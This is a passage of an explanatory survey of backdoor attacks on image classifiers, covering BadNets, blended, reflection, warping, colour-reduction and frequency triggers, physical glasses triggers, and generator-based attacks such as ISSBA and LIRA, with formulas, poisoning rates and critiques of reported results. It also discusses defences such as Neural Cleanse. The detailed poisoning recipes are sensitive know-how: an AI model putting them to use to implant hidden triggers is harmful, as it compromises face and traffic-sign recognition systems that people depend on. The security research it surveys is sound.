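# Hidden-trigger and stealthy backdoor attacks on image classifiers

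## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train the network by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels. They then check its accuracy on test images not used in training.

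A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in an image classifier and that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or change that the attacker chooses. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images about as accurately as a clean one, so an ordinary accuracy check does not expose it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) dates the earliest demonstrations on deep networks to 2017. Later attacks are easiest to understand by comparison with BadNets, a simple attack from that year.

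### The BadNets attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and accepts the trained weights if they score well enough on images the customer has kept aside. A dishonest firm could choose a small patch and a target class, the class it wants the model to output. It pastes the patch onto copies of some training images, labels the copies with the target class and adds them to the training set. It then trains the model more or less as usual. When later shown an image with the patch, the model outputs the target class.

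Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the pasting step as a formula:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the image, p is a pattern of the same size, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If an image pixel has brightness 90 and the patch is white (255), the result outside the patch is 1 × 90 + 0 × 255 = 90, the original brightness. Inside the patch, it is 0 × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255, the brightness of the patch. Mask values between 0 and 1 make the patch partly transparent.

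Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is otherwise always dark. They ran the attack for all 90 pairings of a source class (the true digit) with a different target class (the digit the attacker wants the network to output). Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not classified as the target.

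Gu and colleagues then backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors labelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the square backdoor, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. But the bomb backdoor reduced accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

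The attack works because training reduces the total loss over all examples, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. When the training set includes poisoned images (examples that the attacker has altered), this total has a clean part and a poisoned part. The model can make both small by classifying ordinary images normally and assigning images with the patch to the target class, whatever else they show. Hardly any clean images contain the patch, so learning this association adds almost nothing to the clean part of the loss.

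Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. These neurons kept responding to the trigger after Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a model derived from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The effect was much weaker than in the original network, and the test counted only extra mistakes, whatever the wrong answer was.

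### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Reports of backdoor attacks nearly always include three measurements. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class.

CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten equal classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a poisoning rate of 5% means altering 2,500 training images and a rate of 0.3% means altering 150. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran BadNets at both rates on ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. The attack success rate was 100% at both rates. Clean accuracy was 94.7% with no poisoned images, 94.7% with 150 and 94.5% with 2,500. The drop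 of 0.2 points, or 20 test images, may be due to chance, since retraining from a different random start could shift the result by up to half a point. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the attack success rate was 86.7% at 0.3% poisoning and 100% at 5%.

Papers define attack success rate differently, which affects comparisons between them. Guo and colleagues compute it over triggered images from every class except the target, which on CIFAR-10 leaves 9,000 images. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, does not exclude the target class. Under that formula, a model without a backdoor would score nearly 10% on CIFAR-10 by correctly classifying the images that belong to the target class.

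Poisoning rates are easy to misread because some papers state them as a share of the whole training set and others as a share of the target class. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the share of the target class, so its 10% rate on a five-class set of flower photographs was about 2% of all images. The gap widens with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so an attacker who may alter only target-class images can poison at most 1% of the whole set. Tajalli and colleagues used a rate of 0.7% for such attacks on CIFAR-100, which is 70% of the target class.

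### Two attacks that are not backdoors

An adversarial example is a test image altered, usually very slightly, so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier normally, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when the digits were altered. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor in the model.

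The maker of an adversarial example has to search for a change to which the model already reacts badly, and often has to repeat the search for each new image. A backdoor attacker first picks a trigger, such as a yellow square, and then trains the model to react to it. This attacker needs some access to the training data, the training process or the weights. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because part of a network's purpose is to respond specially to certain properties of its input.

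Poisoning can also target a single test image. The attacker alters some training examples so that the model misclassifies one known picture, then submits that picture unchanged. This attack uses no trigger, and its success does not carry over to other pictures. A backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen, as long as they carry the trigger. Both attacks differ from cruder poisoning, which makes a model generally unreliable and which an accuracy check tends to catch.

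### What the attacker controls

The weakest backdoor attacker can only supply some of the training images. The legitimate developer labels them, or at least checks the labels, so each poisoned image must carry the label a human would give it. This is called the clean-label setting. An attacker who also supplies the labels, for instance by publishing a labelled dataset that others download, can use the BadNets recipe. This is called a dirty-label attack. A backdoor attack can need very few poisoned images. Li and colleagues report an early attack on face recognition that used a single face as its trigger and needed only 5 poisoned examples in a training set of 600,000.

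An attacker who runs the training controls the data and can also choose the loss function and the training settings to make the backdoor easier to implant or harder to find. The outsourcing firm in the BadNets scenario is in this position. Gu and colleagues did almost all their work through poisoned data, but in some of their digit experiments they also had to adjust the step size or the batch size before training would converge, which someone who only supplied images could not have done. Finally, an attacker may edit the weights of a finished model directly and offer the result for download.

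Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared, five need only the training data, four need control of the training process, and one modifies a trained model without using any training data. It makes little sense to rank these attacks on one scale of strength, because they require different access and affect different victims. The victims' defences also differ: a developer who trains on suspect data can inspect it, while a customer who receives a finished model has only the model and any clean images available.

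The shorthand terms for these settings vary in meaning between papers. Li and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the model and the training set, while Guo and colleagues use it for a defender who can inspect the weights.

### Four things called stealth

Authors describe their attacks as "stealthy" on at least four different grounds, and the word alone does not tell a reader which.

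A backdoor attack can be stealthy at test time if the image containing the trigger looks unaltered to a person. This matters when someone monitors the model's inputs, but it matters little when the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, because passers-by would assume it is an ordinary sticker.

An attack can also be stealthy in that its poisoned images look normal to a developer who inspects the training set. The person who inspects these images is often not the person who sees the trigger later, at test time, and an attack can hide its poisoned images well without having an invisible trigger. Narcissus, a later clean-label attack, changes pixels in its CIFAR-10 training images by at most about 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, but by up to about 48 at test time, according to measurements by Tajalli and colleagues.

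Whether an image's label is correct does not depend on whether its trigger is visible. A dog picture with an imperceptible trigger and the label "truck" looks normal, but anyone who reads the label will notice the error. An attacker can also paste a bright square onto a truck picture and leave the correct label "truck" unchanged.

A backdoor can also leave traces inside the model, such as the neurons that Gu and colleagues found to respond only to the trigger. Making the trigger invisible to people does not hide these traces and may make them more noticeable. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues report that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space, the space of a network's internal representations, than attacks with visible ones. They conjecture that this happens because invisible triggers change the pixels less.

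Guo and colleagues use "stealthiness at test time" in a different sense, to mean that clean accuracy is unchanged. An attack must have this property to count as a backdoor, so it does not help distinguish between attacks.

Invisible triggers and hidden triggers are easily confused. An invisible trigger is present in the image but people don't see it, whereas a hidden trigger never appears in the training data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) poisoned a training set with natural-looking, correctly labelled images that did not show the trigger, then pasted the trigger onto test images as a visible patch. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) use "hidden trigger" in the same sense in *Sleeper Agent*. However, Li and colleagues use "hidden backdoor attacks" for attacks with triggers that people cannot perceive, so a paper's title does not reliably indicate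 which kind it describes.

### Gradients, the perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

BadNets requires no calculation beyond pasting a trigger onto each poisoned image. Many subtler attacks compute a separate value for every pixel of every poisoned image, using a method from research on adversarial examples.

During training, the computer calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Together, these slopes are the gradient with respect to the weights. The same calculation can hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as adjustable, which gives one slope for each colour value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, from 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. An attacker who wants the model to fail changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Each change may be far too small to see, but the effects of thousands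 of them on the loss add up.

To keep the change small, the attacker sets a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is an imperfect proxy for what people can see. A change of 8 can be more noticeable on a smooth sky than on gravel, and a small opaque patch exceeds any tight budget although it changes only a few pixels.

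The quick way to spend the budget is a single step, in which every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. But the slopes describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and they change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with the current image marked x_t, each step is

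x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

L is the loss for weights θ and label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and sign keeps only the direction of each slope. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A pixel that starts at 120 and always has an upward slope goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Other pixels may reverse direction as their slopes change. Taking more steps strengthens the attack even against a model trained to resist such attacks. The accuracy of one such model was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under 7 small steps and 45.8% under 20. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst possible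 change, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, the final losses for a given image were close together, so one run is usually about as good as another.

Besides causing misclassification at test time, the method can be used to poison training images. A backdoor attacker replaces the loss with another quantity, such as the distance in feature space between a poisoned image and a picture that carries the trigger, and uses gradient descent to reduce it. The perturbation budget keeps the poisoned image looking close to the original. Computing the gradients requires a network, but an attacker who only supplies images does not have the victim's, which may not exist yet. Such an attacker trains a surrogate model and has to hope that changes computed on it also work on the network the victim eventually trains.

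## Triggers made by a fixed change to the image

The patch in BadNets is easy to see because it replaces every pixel it covers. An attacker can instead use a rule chosen in advance to change the whole image slightly, by mixing in a pattern, adding a reflection, bending the image, rounding its colours or adjusting its frequencies. None of these attacks needs a second neural network to generate the trigger, although some use a surrogate model to choose between candidate triggers.

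### Blending a faint pattern over the image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a pattern k into an image x using a single weight α, the blend ratio:

Π(k, x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Blending a pattern into the whole image uses the BadNets formula with a mask that equals α at every pixel. Suppose an image pixel has brightness 90 and the pattern is white (255) at that point. With α = 0.02, the new brightness is 0.02 × 255 + 0.98 × 90 = 93.3, or 93 after rounding, a change hardly anyone would notice. With α = 0.2, it is 123.

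The attacker can blend the trigger at a low ratio into the training images, which someone may inspect, and at a higher ratio into the test images, where a stronger pattern works better. Chen and colleagues tried this on a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into 115 face photographs at a ratio of 0.02 and labelled them all as one target person. The attack succeeded 83% of the time when they blended the cartoon into test images at a ratio of 0.2, but only 37% of the time at 0.1. With 577 poisoned images, the two rates rose to 99.9% and 93%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97%, compared with 97.8% without poisoning.

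Random noise is harder to notice than a cartoon at the same ratio. At 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, while the noise was hard to make out. Chen and colleagues report a 97% success rate from 115 poisoned images with the noise pattern, but the test images had a ratio of 0.5, so half of every pixel value came from the noise. At a test ratio of 0.2, the success rate was 54%. The poisoned images were therefore much better hidden than the test images that produced the 97% rate.

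A network can learn such a faint pattern because it recurs at the same pixels in every poisoned image while the faces vary. How easily the network learns a pattern also depends on the features it already has. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a face network whose other layers had learned from clean data. With the noise pattern, 11 images gave a success rate of 99.9%, while with the cartoon it took 1,154 images to reach 92.7%.

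The attacker must supply some labelled images but doesn't need to know anything about the model or the other training data. The 115 added images are only about 0.02% of the training set, but the average person in the set had fewer than 500 photographs, so 115 more under one name would make up about a fifth of that person's images. The added images also show other people's faces, so anyone who checks the labels could find them.

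### Reflections

Photographs taken through glass often contain a faint reflection of another scene. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) use such reflections as the trigger, in an attack called Refool. They add a second photograph x_R to the original image x:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ means convolution, and the kernel k determines how the reflection looks. If the reflected scene is in focus, k dims it to between 5% and 40% of its brightness. If the scene is out of focus, k blurs it. For thick glass, which reflects from both surfaces, k produces two faint copies a few pixels apart. The attack picks one of these three effects at random for each image.

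Some photographs work better than others as reflection triggers, so Liu and colleagues searched 5,000 photographs from a public dataset for the 200 most effective. In each round they added 200 reflections to training images, trained a model and counted how many other images each reflection caused the model to assign to the target class. Photographs not used in that round received the median score, so they could be selected in the next. They ran this search only on traffic signs and then used the same 200 photographs against face and object classifiers, so an attacker does not need the victim's dataset to choose them.

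Refool is a clean-label attack. Liu and colleagues added reflections to 20% of the images in the target class, or 0.6% to 3.3% of the whole training set. Success rates ranged from 75% to 92% across five datasets, while a BadNets patch under the same restriction reached 11% to 43%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The reflections differ, so the network cannot just memorise one pattern, but they all look like a second scene laid over the first. That variety also makes the trigger hard to remove. When Liu and colleagues applied a reflection-removal program, the success rate on traffic signs fell only from 91.7% to 85.0%. The variety may also be a drawback for the attacker, since a real reflection in an ordinary photograph could set off the backdoor.

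### Smooth warping

Blending and reflections both add something to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead slightly warps the existing image. Nguyen and Tran reason that people are good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture but poor at noticing slight warping.

The warp starts from a coarse grid of control points over the image, four by four in the main experiments. Each point gets a random horizontal and vertical shift. Nguyen and Tran divide the shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength s = 0.5, so the average shift is half a pixel in each direction. They then interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel, and shorten any shift that would reach beyond the image border. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from the shifted position in the old one. If that position lies halfway between two pixels with brightness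 90 and 110, the new value is 100. The attacker chooses the random shifts once and applies the same warp to every image.

To test how well people could spot different triggers, Nguyen and Tran taught 40 people how the attack worked, then asked them which images were genuine in a mix of 25 traffic-sign images and triggered copies. People mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 8.7% for images with a patch, 2.3% for images with reflections and 1.4% for blended images. So people who know about the attack easily find reflections, though these may look natural to someone who suspects nothing. The warped images that people detected most often showed a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

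Ordinary poisoning with warped images produced a working backdoor, but the network reacted to small pixel-level artefacts of warping rather than to the particular warp. Nguyen and Tran checked the network with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest patch able to push any image into a given class. For the backdoored class, it found a patch of a few scattered pixels, far smaller than the one needed for a clean model, and so flagged the network.

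Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding a second group of warped images to the training, in which they randomly disturbed the attacker's warp but kept the correct labels. In each round of training, about 10% of images carried the exact warp and the target label, 20% carried a disturbed warp, and the rest were unchanged. Artefacts common to all warped images no longer predicted the target class, so the network had to recognise the specific warp. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model assigned 99.6% of images with the exact warp to the target class. It still classified 93.6% of images with a disturbed warp correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 94.2%, and Neural Cleanse no longer flagged it.

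This "noise" training assumes that the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished. The basic version needs only poisoned images with wrong labels. The warp also worked after the images were rephotographed. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the model assigned 96% of the photos to the target class.

### Fewer colours, with dithering

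An ordinary digital image has 256 possible levels for each colour value. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses a reduction in the number of levels as its trigger. With 16 levels, for example, the permitted values are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, so a value of 130 becomes 136. In a smooth area such as a sky, rounding alone can leave visible bands. Dithering hides them by passing each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. The pixel in the example is now 6 too bright, so a neighbour that was also 130 is treated as 124 and rounds to 119. The two pixels average 127.5, which is close to 130, and a viewer at a normal distance mostly sees the average.

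The trigger has no fixed shape, since the change to each pixel depends on the picture, but all triggered images share a restricted set of colour values. Wang, Zhai and Ma found the trigger hard to implant through ordinary training because the changes are so small. They used adversarial attacks to generate contrasting examples, so that the network would learn the exact trigger and not react to other slight changes. They report high success rates on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces. Rounding the colour values needs no trained model, but the contrastive training requires control of the training process.

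### Changing frequency components

An image can also be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, calculates how much of each wave an image contains:

D(u, v) = N_u N_v Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i, j) · cos((2i + 1)uπ / 2H) · cos((2j + 1)vπ / 2W)

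Here x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j of one colour channel, H and W are the height and width, and N_u and N_v are scaling constants. The component D(0, 0) gives the overall brightness, and components with larger u and v represent finer stripes. An inverse formula turns the components back into pixels.

A change to one frequency component spreads over the whole image. In a 32 by 32 image, the scaling constants multiply to at most 1/16, so raising one component by 32 changes no pixel by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) build their FTrojan attack on this effect in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. They convert the image to a format that separates brightness from colour, apply the DCT, add a fixed amount to a middle- and a high-frequency component, and convert the result back. The change is too small at each pixel for people to notice,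 but a network can learn it because the same waves appear in every poisoned image. The attacker only has to supply poisoned images with the target label.

Other attacks choose the frequency components differently. FIBA, designed for medical images, mixes the low-frequency content of a second picture into the original. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door!*, alter the components to which a model is most sensitive, so the attacker needs a model on which to measure that sensitivity.

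The transform that creates these triggers can also expose them. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the average DCT components of clean images with those of images carrying various known triggers. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so extra energy in the high ones stands out. Many triggers designed to look inconspicuous in the pixels add such energy, as does a pasted patch, because sharp edges require high-frequency waves. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, report that FTrojan and FIBA also remain visible in the frequency components.

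### Invisibility against survival under compression and blur

Images are often compressed, resized or smoothed before they reach a classifier, and a trigger made of tiny changes may not survive this. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger that is small, effective and able to survive such processing. The trigger changes three low-frequency components in each colour channel.

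Low-frequency triggers tend to survive blurring and JPEG compression because both weaken mainly high frequencies. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a fine-striped trigger changes three neighbouring pixels by +2, −2 and +2, a plain average leaves a change of only about 0.7 in the middle pixel, while a slow wave that adds 2 to all three still adds 2 after averaging. JPEG compression stores high-frequency components less precisely than low ones because people are less likely to notice their loss. Low frequencies also help to hide the trigger, since natural images already contain so much energy there that a small addition hardly stands out.

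The attacker in this setting only supplies poisoned data, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The search starts with ten random triggers and creates new ones by swapping components between them and randomly changing the components' positions and strengths. To score a trigger, it briefly fine-tunes a surrogate model on images that carry the trigger. It also measures the size of the change and how far the trigger's components lie from the lowest frequency. The search discards a trigger if another is at least as good on all three scores and better on one, then uses the attacker's preferences to choose among the rest. After 20 rounds, the attacker picks one trigger and applies it to every poisoned image.

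Attack success rates exceeded 99% on all five datasets tested when 5% of the training set was poisoned and relabelled. On CIFAR-10, the trigger typically changed pixel values by about 1.5 out of 255. Liu, Qiao and colleagues then processed the CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger before classifying them. The table shows the attack success rates as rounded percentages, including results for a LADDER variant restricted to high frequencies.

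| Trigger | No processing | Light blur | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 50 | Average of all eight operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99 | 15 | 98 | 93 | 73 |
| FTrojan | 100 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| FIBA | 98 | 94 | 82 | 39 | 73 |
| LADDER, high frequencies | 100 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| LADDER, low frequencies | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 90 |

Mild JPEG compression nearly destroys FTrojan and the high-frequency variant, while the low-frequency trigger mostly survives. But the visible BadNets patch survives JPEG better than LADDER does, and fails mainly under blur. As a defence, the light blur also reduced the LADDER model's clean accuracy from 92.8% to 66.4%, whereas JPEG at quality 90 reduced it by only about one point.

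Liu, Qiao and colleagues report LADDER's advantage as "50.09%", meaning percentage points, but this overstates its lead over earlier attacks. Three of the eight triggers in the comparison are LADDER's own variants in other frequency ranges. Some of the averages, such as FTrojan's published 32.6%, also include unprocessed images, while LADDER's 90.2% does not. Over the eight operations alone, the five earlier attacks average about 52%, which is 38 points below LADDER.

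Liu, Qiao and colleagues also found a trade-off between surviving processing and keeping the trigger small. In a separate experiment, they added random noise of equal strength to different parts of the spectrum. At the weakest setting, processing reduced the success rate from 100% to 31% for high-frequency noise, but only from 86% to 82% for low-frequency noise. A weak low-frequency trigger is probably harder for the network to learn because the picture's own content varies so much in that range. Making the noise four times as strong raised the low-frequency figures to 99% before processing and 97% after it, but changed the image more. The search involved the same trade-off. When they dropped the requirement that the trigger be small, 94% of attacks survived processing, but the change was eleven times as large as with all three aims. When they instead dropped the requirement to stay near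 the lowest frequencies, only 25% survived.

The evidence for LADDER's invisibility is weaker than that for its survival. Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured visibility with similarity formulas and tested no human viewers. They also argue that the trigger is hard to find in the frequency components, but their statistic, which measures how steeply an image's energy falls as frequency rises, only partly supports this. The average slope was −1.89 for clean images and −1.82 for both LADDER and FTrojan, so LADDER is no better hidden than FTrojan on this measure. The gap between clean and poisoned images is small compared with the normal variation between images, about 0.38, so the slope would not reliably identify a single poisoned image. Defences that intervene in training did much better than image processing, and three of them reduced LADDER's success rate to 25%, 5% and 0%.

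### Ordinary objects as triggers

Most of the triggers above require altering the image file after the camera produces it. A physical trigger avoids this, and it can be plainly visible if it looks ordinary, like the sticker on a stop sign in the BadNets experiments. Chen and colleagues tested a pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else.

Chen and colleagues first pasted pictures of glasses onto face photographs. Adding 57 such images to the training data under the target person's name gave a success rate of about 90% for medium-sized glasses. The attacker can also blend the glasses faintly into the training images and wear them fully visible at test time. With a blend ratio of 0.2 in training, 57 images with purple sunglasses still gave a success rate above 90%, but black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many images. Chen and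 colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Other glasses did not activate the backdoor, so someone wearing ordinary glasses would be unlikely to reveal it.

Real glasses gave less consistent results. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of black sunglasses and a pair of red-framed reading glasses. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus some digitally edited images, because they found the attack needed both. With the sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, it succeeded for every person in at least one of five photographs. That may be enough at a door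 where the attacker can try several angles, but five people and two pairs of glasses are too few to estimate how often such an attack would work elsewhere.

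## Triggers produced by a trained network

Many of the triggers described so far make the same change to every image, which helps the network learn a faint pattern but also helps a defender detect it. Suppose a trigger makes one pixel brighter by 8 in every poisoned image, while that pixel's brightness varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60. Nobody could spot the change in a single image. But if a defender averages 900 poisoned images, the standard deviation of the average falls to 60/√900 = 2, and the extra 8 stands out against an average of clean images.

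A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger with a search like Neural Cleanse's. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, point out that such a search can succeed only if one pattern works on all images. They therefore train a second network, the generator, to produce a different trigger for each image.

### The input-aware attack

The generator g takes an image x, compresses it into a smaller set of numbers and expands these into a pattern the size of the image. Nguyen and Tran train a similar network beforehand to produce the mask, then freeze it. The attack combines the image, pattern and mask using the BadNets formula.

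Left to itself, the generator could settle on one pattern for all images. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, computed on pairs of different images x and x′:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The loss divides the difference between two images by the difference between their triggers. For images 10 units apart, the loss is 5 when their triggers are 2 units apart and falls to 1 when the triggers are 10 units apart. The generator can reduce this loss only by giving different images different triggers.

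Even when the triggers differ between images, the classifier might react to a feature that all the triggers share, and any trigger would then work on any image. Nguyen and Tran therefore train the classifier on three kinds of input. Each training image has a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the target label, and a 10% chance of receiving a trigger made for a different image and keeping its correct label. Otherwise it stays unchanged. The total loss is the classification loss over these inputs plus the diversity loss, and each training step updates both the generator and the classifier.

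A cross-trigger test measures how often the trained model still correctly classifies an image that carries another image's trigger. The table gives these percentages for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 88.2 |
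| GTSRB | 99.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 |

The triggers are not perfectly exclusive to the images they were generated for. On CIFAR-10, applying a trigger from another image still lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. Accuracy on this test ranged from 80% to 93% as Nguyen and Tran increased the share of mismatched triggers in training.

They also removed parts of the method on CIFAR-10 to see what each contributed. Without the mismatched triggers in training, accuracy on the cross-trigger test fell to about 10%, so a trigger made for one image worked on nearly all of them, and Neural Cleanse easily flagged the model. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to assign identical inputs to both the target class and the true class, so training failed and all three measurements stayed at 10%. With both parts removed, the result was an ordinary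 BadNets model.

The attacker must control the training process, because the attack trains the generator and the classifier together. The attack is designed to evade automated defences more than human inspection. Nguyen and Tran describe their patterns as unnatural and leave less noticeable ones to future work. The patterns survive image processing well. Smoothing the CIFAR-10 images cut clean accuracy to 69.3% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%.

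### ISSBA and hidden strings

An attacker who can only supply data needs a trigger generator that works without access to the victim's classifier. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes one from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocuous material. Its attack, ISSBA, uses the encoder and decoder networks from StegaStamp, an existing system for hiding data in images. The encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a slightly altered image. The decoder predicts the string from the altered image.

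The two networks train together on clean images, with a loss made up of four terms:

L = 2.0 · L_residual + 1.5 · L_perceptual + 0.5 · L_critic + 1.5 · L_message

L_residual penalises large pixel changes. L_perceptual compares the two images in the feature space of another network, which reflects human judgements of similarity better than raw pixel differences do. L_critic comes from a network that learns to tell altered images from originals, and it falls as the two become harder to distinguish. L_message prevents the encoder from minimising these three terms by leaving the image unchanged, because it stays high when the decoder cannot read the string.

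The attacker then hides the same string in some training images, gives them the target label and passes the dataset to the victim, who trains a classifier in the usual way. The pixel changes that carry the string vary with the image, but the classifier learns to associate them with the target class. At test time, the attacker uses the encoder to hide the string in any image and no longer needs the decoder.

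Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and on pictures of 100 celebrities. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A poisoning rate of 2% still gave success rates above 95%. In this dirty-label attack, the attacker only has to poison the training data and does not need to know the victim's network or training settings.

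When Li and colleagues added one image's trigger to another image, the success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on the face images. They suggest that the face triggers transfer because faces resemble one another. They call an attack sample-specific if different images have different triggers, whereas Nguyen and Tran also require that a trigger fail on other images. ISSBA's face triggers do not meet that stricter standard, so the claim that the attack removes the weakness of a shared trigger is less convincing for faces.

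Training the encoder took about seven and a half hours on the ImageNet subset, but an attacker can reuse the trained encoder. When Li and colleagues poisoned ImageNet images with an encoder trained on faces, the attack had a success rate of 99.4%. An encoder trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces. The backdoored classifiers also assigned nearly all images of random noise to the target class once the encoder hid the string in them, so they had evidently learned to recognise traces of the string largely independently of the picture.

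The evidence that ISSBA's triggers are invisible is limited. On ImageNet, ISSBA changed pixel values by up to about 83 out of 255, compared with 23 for a faintly blended square. Li and colleagues argue that the blended square is nonetheless easier to see, especially on dark backgrounds, and that their own images look natural. They show example images but report no test with human viewers.

### LIRA and alternating training

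ISSBA's encoder learns to make a string readable to its decoder, which may require larger changes to the image than the classifier needs to detect a trigger. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, instead train the generator directly against the classifier they want to backdoor. The generator g adds a small change to each image, T(x) = x + g(x), and no pixel may change by more than ε. They set ε to 0.005 of the range of pixel values, or about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

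The classifier has weights θ and the generator has weights ξ. Training looks for the θ that minimises this sum over all training images:

Σᵢ [ α · L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · L(f_θ(T_ξ\*(xᵢ)), η(yᵢ)) ]

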